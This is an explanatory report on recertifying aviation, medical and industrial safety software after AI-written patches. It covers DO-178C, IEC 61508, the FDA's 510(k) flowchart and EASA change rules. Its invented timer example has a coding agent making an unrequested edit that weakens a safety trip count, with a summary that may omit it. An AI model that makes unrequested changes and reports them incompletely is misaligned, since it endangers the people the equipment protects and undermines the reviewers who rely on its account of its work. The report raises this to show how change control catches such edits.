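# Recertifying safety-critical software after AI-authored patches

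## Certification, legacy control software and AI-written patches

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can injure or kill people. It moves the control surfaces of airliners, meters drugs through infusion pumps and shuts down chemical plants when the pressure in a vessel gets too high. Before such software first goes into service, someone outside the programming team usually accepts evidence that it is safe enough. Later changes to the code can make some of that evidence out of date. Recertification is the work and approvals needed to show that the changed software still meets the basis for that acceptance.

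An AI-written patch is a change to conventional source or binary code that comes wholly or mainly from a large language model, or from an agent built on one. The result is ordinary code that differs only in who or what wrote it, and no neural network runs in the aircraft or pump that uses it. Whether existing certification rules can accept these patches is an open question, and it is hardest to answer for old systems with gaps in their records.

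### Who certifies what

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certify the design of a model of aircraft, engine or propeller by issuing a type certificate, and they authorise some items of equipment separately. They approve software as part of one of these, so a program's approval does not transfer from one aircraft model to another. Even to reuse an old program unchanged, a company must first review the program's service history, including any safety-related problems in earlier installations and any open problem reports.

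In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) itself clears or approves most medical devices of any consequence before they go on sale. In the European Union, a notified body reviews the manufacturer's evidence and issues a certificate, and the manufacturer then puts the CE mark on the device. A notified body is an organisation, often a private company, that a national government has designated to do these reviews.

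Industrial safety systems have no single counterpart to the FAA. The maker of a safety controller commonly hires an independent assessor, such as one of the German TÜV companies. The consultancy Gofore (2025) notes that this third-party assessment is sometimes called "safety certification". The assessor's certificate helps the maker sell the controller to plant owners, who remain responsible to the workplace-safety regulator for the plant as a whole. Depending on the industry, "certified" can therefore mean that a government has given permission or that a hired expert has given an opinion, so the first question about recertifying an AI-written patch is who would do it.

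### Law, standard and guidance

Laws, standards and guidance have different force, though people often confuse them. The difference is clearest in aviation. The law for large aeroplanes requires equipment to perform its intended function under foreseeable operating conditions, but contains almost nothing specific on software. The detail is in DO-178C, a standard written by an industry committee. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), an advisory circular that serves as guidance, connects the two by recognising DO-178C as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of complying with the law. The circular is not a regulation and applicants don't have to use it, but those who do must follow it in all applicable respects.

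EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), the matching European document, allows an applicant to propose an alternative to DO-178C, provided that it gives an equivalent level of software safety and EASA approves it for the product. A developer whose AI-written patch fits badly with some clause of DO-178C could therefore lawfully use another method, but would have to persuade EASA that an untried method is as good as the one everybody else uses. For a small patch, this would rarely be worth the trouble.

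IEC 61508, the main standard for industrial systems, has a weaker legal position. Its publisher, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), issues standards as recommendations and does not itself attest that products conform to them. The European Union has not harmonised IEC 61508 under any of its directives, so a manufacturer who follows it cannot presume on that basis that a product meets EU law. It still has influence because customers write it into contracts, committees base industry-specific standards on it, and inspectors can treat it as a measure of good practice. For medical software, the FDA recognises IEC 62304 as a consensus standard, so a manufacturer may declare conformity with it in an application instead of arguing each point from scratch.

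### Three standards and their grades

IEC 61508 deals with functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly when needed. The current edition is IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010). Part 3 covers software and includes requirements for organisations that modify it. The standard grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, according to how dependable they must be. A risk analysis of the plant, rather than the standard itself, determines the SIL of each function. For a function that acts only in emergencies, SIL 2 corresponds to an average probability of dangerous failure between one in a thousand and one in a hundred each time it is needed, and each higher level reduces that probability tenfold. The standard does not allow anyone to claim that a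 single system will do better than one dangerous failure in 100,000 demands or, if it works continuously, one in a billion hours.

RTCA, an American standards organisation, developed DO-178C with its European counterpart EUROCAE, which publishes the same text as ED-12C. The standard dates from December 2011. It assigns software a level based on the worst effect that a failure could have on the aircraft and the people in it. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Levels B, C and D cover hazardous, major and minor effects, and Level E covers software whose failure has no effect on safety. The developer must satisfy 71 objectives at Level A, 69 at B, 62 at C, 26 at D and none at E. An objective is a result to demonstrate, for example that the source code complies with the requirements written for it. The developer largely chooses which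 activities to carry out, but must set them out in a plan and follow it.

IEC 62304, published in 2006 and amended in 2015, covers the life cycle of medical device software, including maintenance. It assigns software to a safety class based on the harm that could result after controls outside the software are taken into account. Software is in class A if it cannot contribute to a hazardous situation, or if the outside controls keep the remaining risk acceptable. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the software is in class B when the possible injury is not serious and class C when it is serious or fatal. A mechanical valve that limits the flow from an infusion pump can therefore lower the class of the pump's software. Class A software is exempt from the requirements for architectural design, detailed design and unit testing, which are strictest for class C. The lettering runs opposite to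 that used for aircraft software, where A is the most demanding grade.

None of these grades measures how many bugs a program contains. Hardware parts wear out at random, and engineers can estimate the rate from records of earlier failures. Software faults are systematic, meaning that they are present in every copy and appear whenever the same conditions return. IEC's voting draft for the next edition (2025) accepts that nobody can in general put a probability on systematic failures, but it allows developers to claim the numerical target for a safety function if they have met all the requirements of the standard. A SIL claim for software is therefore largely a claim about how people specified, designed, checked and documented it.

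*Can AI Code Be Safe?*, by the chip maker Analog Devices, lists sixteen properties that IEC 61508 expects of safety software, among them correctness, predictability and the ability to be safely modified. These properties should emerge from a life cycle with more than 200 requirements, rather than from developers building in each one separately. Analog Devices asks whether this can still happen when AI generates the code, as with an AI-written patch. The doubt is reasonable but easy to overstate, because most of the evidence comes from reviews, analyses and tests that people can carry out on any code, whoever wrote it. Some evidence does depend on the author, such as the reasons for a design choice. A language model's explanation of that choice, however fluent, is a poor substitute for a record that an engineer made while deciding.

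### The third edition of IEC 61508

The IEC is close to replacing Edition 2, the 2010 text. It registered the final text of the third edition of Part 3 (2026) on 1 June 2026, and voting closed on 13 November. At the start of December, the catalogue entry still listed the new edition as in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*, a page from a British industry group whose members help to revise the standard, gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. For now, assessors review patches against Edition 2.

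Several of the changes affect patches. Part 3 adds requirements for regression testing, which repeats earlier tests to show that a change has not broken what worked before. It also collects in one table the requirements for traceability, the recorded two-way links between requirements, design, code and tests. A new annex covers off-line support tools, such as compilers, that help produce the software but do not run in the finished product. In Part 1, which contains the general requirements, IEC's new text (2026) gives more detail on the competence of the people involved and introduces levels of independence for those who carry out assurance work. It also clarifies how artificial intelligence relates to the standard's scope. A company that plans to use coding agents on a SIL-rated product over the next few years would benefit from reading both editions.

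### What recertification consists of

Recertification is a set of tasks that different people do at different times. Approval by an outside body is only one of them, and some changes are never submitted to an outside body.

The FAA's circular sets out the steps for legacy airborne software, meaning software approved under DO-178C's predecessors. The developer first reviews the software's service history and corrects any known deficiencies in the old development process. The developer then checks whether the software's old level is high enough for the planned use. Under the 1980s standard DO-178A, for instance, Level 2 software can serve where the aircraft needs Level B, C or D, but not Level A. The next step is a change impact analysis, a documented study of which requirements, code, tests and hazards the change can affect. This analysis determines how much verification is needed to show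 that each output of development meets its requirements. The developer does the verification and summarises the results of the analysis for the authority. If the work involves new or modified software tools, the developer must also determine whether they need qualification, which is evidence that a tool can be trusted for a stated use without fully checking its output.

A developer may change an old system under the version of the standard that governed its original approval, however old, but only on certain conditions. The most demanding is that the developer has maintained the original plans, processes and working environment and can still use them. If the developer has lost them, under FAA guidance it should bring all its processes up to DO-178C and make the change under that standard. A one-line fix can therefore require a large amount of unrelated work, and the burden is the same whether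 a person or a model wrote the fix.

The other two standards divide the work in broadly the same way. Both require someone to analyse the change, redo the affected development work, test the result and update the records. An AI system might be very good at one of these tasks and useless at another, so a plant owner would learn little from a single verdict on whether AI can do recertification.

### How a coding agent produces a patch

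A large language model is a neural network that generates text, including code, piece by piece from patterns in its training data. A coding agent is a program that lets such a model act on a computer. An engineer gives the agent a task in ordinary language, often by pasting in a fault report. The agent searches the source files, opens the ones that look relevant and writes an edit. It then compiles the code, runs the tests and returns any error messages to the model. The cycle repeats until the tests pass or the agent reaches a limit on time or cost. The engineer then receives a list of the lines removed and added, usually with a short summary written by the model.

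The agent can use only the files it can open, so it cannot take into account the reason for a constant if that reason is in a paper binder or in the memory of an engineer who retired ten years ago. A human newcomer to the project has the same handicap but can go to the plant and ask. Where old documents exist, a company can narrow the gap by scanning them and giving the agent access. Tests matter even more, because the agent commonly stops when they pass. If the tests do not cover some behaviour of the program, the agent can change that behaviour and the tests will still pass.

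AI-written patches are attractive for old control systems because these systems still need repairs that few engineers want to make. A plant controller or an avionics box may stay in service for decades, long after its programmers have left and its compiler is no longer sold. Few engineers want to learn an ageing code base for one repair, and those who can do it are expensive. Yet faults keep appearing, some because the equipment has run for longer, or in other conditions, than anyone tested in the laboratory. An AI agent trained on thousands of examples of common mistakes can read unfamiliar code quickly and propose a repair within minutes.

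AI agents speed up the drafting of patches more than they speed up the work of producing certification evidence. Someone still has to work out what each change affects, run tests on the real hardware and put the records in order. When drafting was slow, it helped to limit how many changes were proposed. With agents, drafts can accumulate faster than the few people competent to judge them can review them. How far those reviewers can rely on a draft depends on how reliable AI-written patches have proved.

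### The timer patch

The discussion from here on uses an invented example. A chemical plant has a controller that monitors the pressure in a vessel and trips (shuts the process down) when the pressure is too high. The risk analysis assigned this function SIL 2. The controller trips only after a 500-millisecond delay has run out and three readings have come back high, so that a brief spike does not stop the plant. Its program is written in C, a 1970s language still common in such equipment, and parts of its documentation are missing.

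The program keeps time by counting milliseconds in an unsigned 32-bit variable called `now`. Such a variable can hold values from 0 to 4,294,967,295. One millisecond after the highest value it returns to 0, as the odometer of an old car does, and this happens every 49.7 days of continuous running. To start a delay, the program adds the length of the delay to `now` and stores the sum as `deadline`. It then checks again and again whether the deadline has passed:

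```c
if (now >= deadline)
```

Suppose a delay starts when `now` is 4,294,967,000. Adding 500 gives 4,294,967,500, which is too large for the variable, so the stored deadline wraps to 204. Because `now` is already greater than 204, the program immediately treats the delay as over, and the controller loses its protection against spikes.

The same line can also fail in the dangerous direction. Suppose the deadline is 4,294,967,200, just below the top of the range, and the program is busy for the last tenth of a second before the counter wraps. When it next checks, `now` is a small number such as 10. The test is false and stays false until the counter climbs back to the deadline nearly 49.7 days later, so a trip that depends on that delay does not happen when it should.

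Faults of this kind have reached certified aircraft. In 2015 the FAA issued an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to operators, for the Boeing 787. A software counter in the aircraft's generator control units would overflow after 248 days of continuous power and put the units into a fail-safe mode. If all four main units had been switched on together, the aircraft could lose all its alternating-current power at once, even in flight. The FAA ordered operators to switch the power off and on at regular intervals while Boeing worked on new software. The 248-day limit fits a signed 32-bit counter of hundredths of a second, which overflows after 248.6 days. The generator software had been certified like the rest of the aircraft, so the human-written baseline can contain such errors too.

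In the invented plant an engineer gives the fault report to a coding agent, and the agent replaces the test with this one:

```c
if ((int32_t)(now - deadline) >= 0)
```

This well-known idiom repairs the fault. It subtracts the deadline from the current time and reads the result as a signed number, which is negative before the deadline and zero or positive from then on. With `now` at 4,294,967,000 and `deadline` at 204, the unsigned subtraction gives 4,294,966,796, and the same 32 bits read as a signed number are −500. This correctly shows that the delay has 500 milliseconds to go. The idiom works only for delays shorter than half the range of the counter, about 24.8 days. It also relies on the compiler to convert large unsigned values to negative ones in the usual way, which the C standard leaves to each compiler. A half-second delay is well within the limit, but an engineer would have to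 look up how a twenty-year-old compiler handles the conversion.

A few lines further down, the agent has also cut the number of high readings needed for a trip from three to two, which nobody asked for. This makes a needless shutdown on a noisy sensor more likely, and shutting down and restarting a chemical process carries its own risks, so requiring less evidence for a trip is not necessarily more cautious. The three may have come from the original hazard study, or a programmer may have picked it because the sensor was noisy. The code does not show which, and the document that might have explained it is among those missing.

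## Which changes need new approval

The engineer who receives the timer patch must soon decide whether it needs approval from outside the company. Aviation authorities, device regulators and the committee behind the industrial standard have each set a test for this. The tests differ in wording, and even more in what happens when a change fails them. The company that changes the software nearly always applies the test first, and may not learn that the authority disagrees until an inspection or an accident.

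### Minor and major changes to aircraft

New software in an aircraft changes the design its type certificate covers, and US law classifies such changes as minor or major. Under section 21.93, in the August 2026 text of eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*, a minor change has "no appreciable effect" on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major. According to the FAA, a company that holds a type certificate must classify its own changes, and some companies may approve minor ones themselves before sending the agency any data. For a major change, the company must supply the data, show that the change and the areas it affects meet the rules, and certify that it has complied.

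The European rule, 21.A.91, has almost the same wording. Neither rule mentions software, but EASA's guidance does. Under that guidance, a change should count as major if a failure of the function concerned would be catastrophic or hazardous. Any change to Level A or B executable code is also major, unless it only varies a parameter within a range that the company verified for the previous certification. At Level C, only a deep change is major, such as re-engineering the program for a new processor. Moving software to a higher or lower level is also a major change. EASA tells applicants to apply the same principles to software developed under older guidelines.

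Suppose the timer code ran in a Level B avionics box. The repair would be a major change, even though it is one line long, because the new comparison changes the executable code. The unrequested cut from three readings to two changes only a constant, so it may face a less strict test than the correct repair. If it shipped alone and the earlier tests had covered a count of two, it could avoid being classed as major under the software criterion, though the general criterion on hazardous functions might still make it major.

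The class also determines who may apply. In Europe, anyone can seek approval for a minor change, but only the certificate holder can apply for a major one by the ordinary route. Anyone else making a major change needs a supplemental type certificate, a separate approval for modifying someone else's design. A repair firm that used a coding agent to fix an avionics box its manufacturer no longer supports would usually need one.

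Aviation law also uses the term "significant", which people easily confuse with "major". A changed product must in principle meet the airworthiness rules in force on the day of the application, which could be decades newer than the aircraft. The FAA waives this requirement for changes it finds not significant. It considers each change together with the relevant earlier ones, and a change is automatically significant if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. A timer repair would almost certainly stay under the old rules, even if it is a major change.

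### The FDA's flowchart for devices

Most moderate-risk medical devices reach the US market through a 510(k), a notification in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The manufacturer must submit a new 510(k) if a change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", for better or worse, or if it alters the intended use in a major way. The manufacturer may not distribute the changed version until the FDA clears it.

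The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) turns this test into a flowchart. The FDA still lists the guidance as final, although the quality rules it cites have since changed. It is not binding, and it does not cover the highest-risk devices, which need a fuller approval. Bug fixes, patches and "tweaks" all count as design changes under the guidance, whatever the manufacturer calls them.

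Question 1 is whether the manufacturer made the change solely to strengthen cybersecurity, with no other impact on the software or device. If so, a new 510(k) is unlikely to be necessary, and the manufacturer keeps a written record of its reasoning on file. The FDA's examples are a patch for a vulnerability that the manufacturer found in its own review, and added encryption and passcodes for remote users. A manufacturer that finds any side effect has to continue to the other questions.

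Question 2 is whether the change solely returns the device to the specification of the version that the FDA last cleared. The FDA gives the example of a laboratory analyser that merges new records with old ones when a table is full. If the requirements were right and a programmer made a coding error, the manufacturer only has to document the fix on file. In a second version of the example, a badly worded requirement caused the error. The manufacturer rewrites the requirement and adds a separate database, so it has to continue to question 3. It also has to continue when requirements were missing, incomplete or ambiguous and it must change both the specification and the code.

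Both parts of Question 3 concern serious harm, meaning an injury that needs professional medical treatment or something worse. In 3a, the manufacturer considers whether the change creates or alters a hazard, or a cause of a hazard, that could lead to such harm and that the cleared device does not already control. In 3b, it considers whether the change adds or modifies a measure needed to prevent such harm. If the answer to either is yes, the change probably needs a new 510(k).

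Question 4 is about clinical function and performance, such as response times and delivery rates. A manufacturer needs a new 510(k) if it speeds up an analyser by 20% by shortening a chemical reaction, because the results may suffer, but not if it gains 5% by moving samples to the needle sooner. Some awkward cases follow the four questions. For example, switching compilers or completely rewriting a core algorithm can require a submission even when the performance claims stay the same.

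If the risk assessment shows that a change could significantly affect safety, the manufacturer needs a new 510(k) even when every test passes. A coding agent's report that all tests passed is therefore not enough to decide whether a patch needs one. If testing produces unexpected results, the manufacturer must reconsider any earlier decision not to submit.

### The timer patch in the flowchart

Suppose the timer code is in an infusion pump. It stops the motor when line pressure stays high for 500 milliseconds and three readings confirm it, because high pressure can mean a blocked line. Suppose also that the manufacturer still has the cleared specification, and that the specification sets both the delay and the number of readings. The answers are then roughly as follows.

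| Question | Timer repair alone | Timer repair with the count cut to two |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Solely cybersecurity? | No | No |
| 2. Solely restores the cleared specification? | Yes: file the reasoning | No |
| 3a. New or altered risk of serious harm, not already controlled? | Not reached | Possibly, since a false stop can interrupt a vital drug |
| 3b. New or altered measure against serious harm? | Not reached | Probably yes |
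| Likely result | No new 510(k) | New 510(k) |

Two of the FDA's examples, both about a surgical robot, show how to answer question 3b. The robot halts when the readings from two position sensors differ by more than a set amount. In the first example, the manufacturer widens the tolerance to reduce false alarms. It finds the wider tolerance safe in its own analysis, but must submit a new 510(k) because it has altered a risk control that the cleared device relied on. In the second, it reduces false alarms with a better calculation and still meets the original limit on movement, so it can go on to question 4. The cut to two readings is closer to the first example because it changes the condition for stopping, and it is not exempt just because it makes the pump stop sooner.

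For old devices, whether the manufacturer still has the specification can matter more than the size of the patch. If the specification for the timer is missing, the manufacturer can't show that the repair restores the device to it, so it has to write a new requirement and answer no to question 2. Under 3a, the counter overflow is then a newly identified reason why a blocked line might go unnoticed. If that could seriously injure a patient and nothing else in the pump would catch it, the same line of code now probably needs a new 510(k).

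The guidance is less clear about repairs that make a device safer. A change that the manufacturer intends to have a significant effect on safety, for instance by reducing a known risk, needs a new 510(k) regardless of the flowchart's result. Repairing a pump that might fail to stop could count as such a change. Yet the FDA's examples of restoring a specification include fixing a barcode fault that could have attached results to the wrong patient, and that manufacturer only had to keep its reasoning on file. The pump's manufacturer could reasonably rely on that example, but calling the FDA division that cleared the device would be an easy precaution.

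Manufacturers must assess simultaneous changes both separately and together, and may ship the harmless ones immediately if they do not depend on the rest. The pump's manufacturer could therefore restore the count of three and release the timer repair without delay, but only if someone noticed the second edit. If the agent's summary mentioned only the timer, an engineer who relied on it to answer question 2 would put an uncleared risk control into use.

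### European devices and machinery

In European device law, the term "significant change" applies narrowly, to devices certified under the directives that the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) replaced. The MDR lets manufacturers keep selling these devices until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the risk class, on conditions that include making no significant change to the design or intended purpose. *MDCG 2020-3* (2020, revised 2023), guidance from a committee of national authorities called the Medical Device Coordination Group, interprets the term and includes a flowchart for software. Under this guidance, bug fixes and security updates generally don't count as significant, while a changed algorithm or a new diagnostic function can.

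A change that crosses this line has much heavier consequences than one that needs a new 510(k). The changed device loses its transitional status, and the manufacturer cannot sell it until the whole device has a certificate under the MDR. An old pump might need new clinical evidence as well as new software records. The timer repair would probably pass as a bug fix. The altered count looks more like a changed algorithm, and a manufacturer would be rash to risk the product's certificate by treating it as a bug fix.

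For devices that already have an MDR certificate, the manufacturer needs its notified body's approval for changes that could affect the device's safety and performance or the conditions for its use. This is a low threshold because, unlike the American test, it doesn't require the possible effect to be significant.

Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the duties of a manufacturer for the machinery the change affects. A substantial modification is a physical or digital change, made after the machine is on the market, that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan. The change must also create a new hazard or increase an existing risk, and the machine must need either extra guards or protective devices that involve altering its safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable and strong.

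The last condition makes the test poorly suited to software patches. If a factory owner let an agent edit the safety program of a metal press, and the edit weakened it, the risk would rise. But the obvious remedy would be to undo the edit, which needs no new guard, so the owner could argue that the modification was not substantial. Workplace-safety law would still apply to the owner, but the machinery test alone would be a poor way to catch faulty patches.

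### The authorised request in industry

IEC 61508 requires every software change, however small, to follow its modification procedure. Under Part 3 of the current edition, a modification can begin only after someone has issued an authorised modification request. The request must describe the proposed change, the reasons for it and the hazards it may affect. An impact analysis follows. If the change affects functional safety, the developers return to the appropriate phase of the life cycle and work forward from there.

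The authorisation is internal and comes from whoever the company's safety plan names. Whether an outside body also reviews the change depends on the product. A safety controller's certificate commonly identifies particular software versions, so the maker must take a new version back to its assessor to keep selling the controller as certified. A plant owner who changes the application program in one plant may have no certificate to renew, but must be able to justify the change to a safety inspector.

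This rule handles the timer patch better than the more elaborate tests do. The plant's request would cover the timer fault, but no request covers the change to the number of readings. That edit is therefore unauthorized, and nobody needs to debate whether two readings are safer than three before removing it. A company could apply the same rule to any agent in any industry by rejecting every changed line that it cannot match to a request.

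### Who or what wrote the change

None of these tests depends on who or what wrote the change. A Level A edit is major whether an engineer or a language model wrote it, and the FDA's four questions all concern the change's purpose and effect. Using AI to write a patch therefore doesn't by itself require new approval or exempt the patch from it.

A patch's author can still matter indirectly. EASA treats a change as major when the company demonstrates compliance by methods that the agency has not previously accepted for that kind of change. Using a model to review code, or to generate the tests meant to prove it correct, might well count as such a method and could turn a minor change into a major one, but using a model only to write the code would not. IEC 61508 comes closest to addressing authorship, because it requires the plan for a modification to identify the staff and the competence they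 need. However, that requirement applies after the change is requested and does not determine whether it needs approval.

There are good reasons to leave authorship out of the tests for new approval. Regulators would struggle to police a rule based on it, since engineers already use AI for anything from finishing a line to writing a whole module, and the finished code does not show which. A rule that penalised AI-written patches would also reward companies for hiding them. But the present tests are weak because they begin with the manufacturer's own description of the change. An engineer who accepted a patch from an agent has to find out what it was meant to do and roughly what else it touched, which an engineer who wrote it by hand would already know.

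Volume is a second weakness, because each of an agent's many small fixes may fall below the threshold while together they can change the product enough to need a 510(k). The FDA anticipated this kind of gradual change, so manufacturers must compare each new version with the one the agency last cleared, rather than with the previous version. A company that assesses patches only one by one will miss the point at which it needs a 510(k).

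### Predetermined change control plans

Manufacturers can avoid repeated submissions if the authority approves future changes in advance. In the United States, a manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan when it applies to market a device. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the FDA reviews the plan with the device, and the manufacturer may then make the listed updates without a new submission. The manufacturer must follow the authorised plan exactly. A change that is outside the plan or fails its acceptance criteria needs a new submission.

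These plans became popular because of devices that contain machine learning. A program that looks for tumours in scans may improve when its maker retrains it on more scans. The maker can say beforehand what will change (the numbers inside the model), what will stay the same, which test images it will use, and what minimum accuracy the new version must reach. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the final guidance for such devices. It covers "AI-enabled" device software, which means the device must contain a model, so a pump that runs ordinary C code doesn't qualify just because an AI edited the code.

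McCarty (2025) reported in *FDA, IMDRF at loggerheads over scope of PCCP guidances* that the FDA has separate guidance for all other devices, including those with conventional software. The FDA's priorities for fiscal 2026 still listed that guidance as unfinished. For fiscal 2027, the agency plans to finish its life-cycle guidance for AI-enabled devices and to draft advice on generative AI, according to Taylor (2026) in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. It is unclear whether that advice will cover code that generative AI writes for conventional devices.

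Other countries may take a simpler approach. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* in August 2026. It gives regulators principles for their own rules and lists what a manufacturer's plan should contain, according to *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), a blog post from the insurer Medmarc, notes that the document covers software in general, with or without AI. It has no legal force until a national regulator adopts it.

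Even where a plan for ordinary code is legally possible, an AI agent's edits are hard to describe in advance. A bug fix can touch any line, and nobody knows which until the bug turns up, so the FDA would learn almost nothing from a plan that allowed an agent to "correct faults as they arise." Retraining is easier to describe because it changes one known part of a product, and the maker can measure the result numerically.

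A narrow plan is more plausible. A manufacturer might list one kind of edit, such as replacing time comparisons that fail at overflow with the subtraction form, and forbid changes to any other line. The plan could require tests on both sides of the overflow and a limit on the length of every delay. It would cover the timer repair but not the altered count. But a repair that restores the cleared specification can usually go ahead without a plan, so a plan would help only in cases like the pump with the missing specification. The owner of an old device would also have to file the kind of submission it hoped to avoid before the plan could be authorised.

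### Security fixes that cannot wait

Most of these rules suit a company that can take its time, but a security flaw may need a quick fix because an attacker may be looking for it too. Section 524B of the US device law therefore requires manufacturers to patch "cyber devices", which are devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. In its February 2026 cybersecurity guidance, the FDA interprets this definition broadly enough to include a device whose only connection is a USB port.

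The manufacturer of such a device must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, and a list of the device's software components. It must patch known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a reasonable regular cycle. Critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks need a patch as soon as possible, outside that cycle. The manufacturer must still check whether each patch needs a new 510(k), and the FDA refers manufacturers to its 2017 flowchart for this. A pure security patch will normally exit the flowchart at question 1, with no new 510(k) needed.

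Section 524B applies when a manufacturer submits an application, including one for a modification, so it can reach old products too. If the altered trip count forced the maker of a twenty-year-old pump with a USB port to file a new 510(k), it would also have to produce the component list and the vulnerability plan. This is probably good for patients in the long run, but it also gives the maker a strong reason to keep every patch below the threshold for a new 510(k), or to write no patches at all.

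Aviation has no counterpart to question 1. EASA treats a change as major if it could allow unauthorised electronic access and the company must reduce that risk to prevent an unsafe condition. Its examples include changing a security control between a more closed part of the aircraft's network and a more open one. Tightening such a control may therefore require the major-change process, while a device maker who adds encryption can often just file a note.

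The Cyber Resilience Act is the main law for industrial products in Europe. It exempts medical devices and certified aviation equipment because they have their own rules. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, even in products sold years ago. They must give an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. From 11 December 2027, when the remaining duties begin, they must also fix vulnerabilities without delay and, where technically feasible, issue security updates separately from updates that change how a product works. An agent's patch that closed a security hole and also cut the trip count would break that rule.

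While a fix is on its way, a company can often reduce the danger by disconnecting a device from the network, putting a firewall in front of it or switching off a feature. Under the FDA's 2016 guidance on security after sale, a manufacturer that faces an uncontrolled risk should tell customers about such interim controls within 30 days and distribute a fix within 60. If it does so and meets some other conditions, the agency does not intend to enforce certain reporting duties. Until the timer fault is fixed, the plant can simply restart the controller once a month during a planned stop, so that the counter never reaches its limit. The FAA chose the same kind of remedy for the Boeing 787.

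### Patching fast or re-approving fully

The dispute over speed intensified in 2026. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities recorded that year by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws also roughly doubled.

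Supporters of fast patching point out that an unpatched flaw is also a safety hazard. AI helps attackers as well as defenders, and attackers may exploit a flaw soon after it becomes public. The FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the manufacturer, and every pump in the field runs the old code during the review. Supporters therefore argue that a rule that delays a good patch puts the approval process ahead of patient safety.

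Those who want full re-approval reply that a mistake in a patch reaches every copy at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted hospitals and airlines around the world. They also note that attackers exploit little more than 1% of recorded flaws, and that many plant controllers are on networks that outsiders can't easily reach. For such a controller, a hurried patch may well be more dangerous than the flaw.

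Each argument is sound for different equipment, and the FDA's first question is a reasonable way to divide the cases. If attackers can reach a device and the patch affects only its security, waiting for approval adds risk and has little benefit. When a patch changes the part of the program that trips a reactor or meters a drug, the company should use an interim control and take the time to check the patch. This division works only if the first kind of patch solely affects security, which is hardest to establish when an AI wrote it.

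It is also doubtful that lighter approval rules would save much time. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, published by Infosecurity Magazine in November 2026, describes VulnCheck's review of the AI company Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by its models. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Most maintainers of general-purpose software don't need a regulator's permission to release a fix, yet they were still far behind. The delay must come largely from understanding each report, writing a fix and checking that it breaks nothing else. Makers of safety-critical software would still have to do all of that work even if there were no approval rules.

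## Working out what a patch can affect

Before testing a patch, engineers use a change impact analysis to work out what else it could break. The analysis starts at the changed lines, follows their effects through the program and the equipment it controls, and ends with a list of tests to repeat. If engineers miss a dependency in the analysis, those tests often won't cover it. The approval decision also depends on the analysis, because nobody can claim that a change has no appreciable effect on safety without knowing what it affects.

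### The FDA's recall count

A short edit is often safer than a long one, but the FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) contains the best-known evidence against relying on this. The agency studied 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998 and attributed 242 of them to software failures. In 192 of those (79%), manufacturers had introduced the defect when they changed the software after its first production and distribution.

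These figures are old, and they don't show how often a change goes wrong, because the FDA counted recalls, not changes. A device has one first release and perhaps dozens of later ones, so later changes have more chances to introduce a defect. Even so, in about four of every five software recalls, the defect wasn't in the product when it was first sold.

The FDA expects manufacturers to validate software again after any change, because "a seemingly small local change may have a significant global system impact". In a 2003 order on software approval, the FAA ruled out counting lines of code as a way to show that a change is minor.

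### From the changed lines to the tests

The analysis must start from the exact version now running in the equipment. The engineer compares it with the new version file by file and lists every difference, including changes to settings, build scripts and the compiler. For an AI-written patch, this list has to come from the comparison, not from the agent's summary.

The engineer then looks for control dependencies, where one part of the program determines whether and when another part runs. Searching for every call to a changed function finds most of them. The search can miss calls made through a stored address, and it can miss interrupts, which are hardware signals that make the processor drop its current task and run another.

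A data dependency arises when one part of a program uses a value that another part writes, even if neither part calls the other. For example, an interrupt may update a 32-bit clock while a 16-bit processor is reading it in two halves. The processor then gets half of the old time and half of the new, and the result can be wrong by more than a minute. For each affected part, the engineer looks for other parts that depend on it, and stops when there are no new ones or when there is a good reason why the effect goes no further.

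Some effects come from how the patch uses the hardware. Extra instructions take time, and a control program that finishes its cycle late can be as dangerous as one that calculates the wrong answer. The patch may also use more memory or put more traffic on a shared data link. In its 2003 order, the FAA gave examples of changes that could harm safety, such as one that left less than 5% of memory or less than 10% of processing time free. Staying above those margins did not by itself show that a change was safe.

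The engineer next goes back to the safety analysis and checks whether each affected function could now cause a listed hazard or fail to prevent one. Someone who knows the plant or the patient has to take part, because the engineer can't tell from the code alone that, for example, a valve must stay still during start-up.

The last step is to choose the tests. For older software moving to a newer aircraft, the FAA expected full verification of the changed parts. Parts that were affected but unchanged needed tests of their interfaces and of the requirements involved, but the developer did not always have to measure again how much of their internal code the tests exercised. The developer could generally rely on the earlier approval for everything else.

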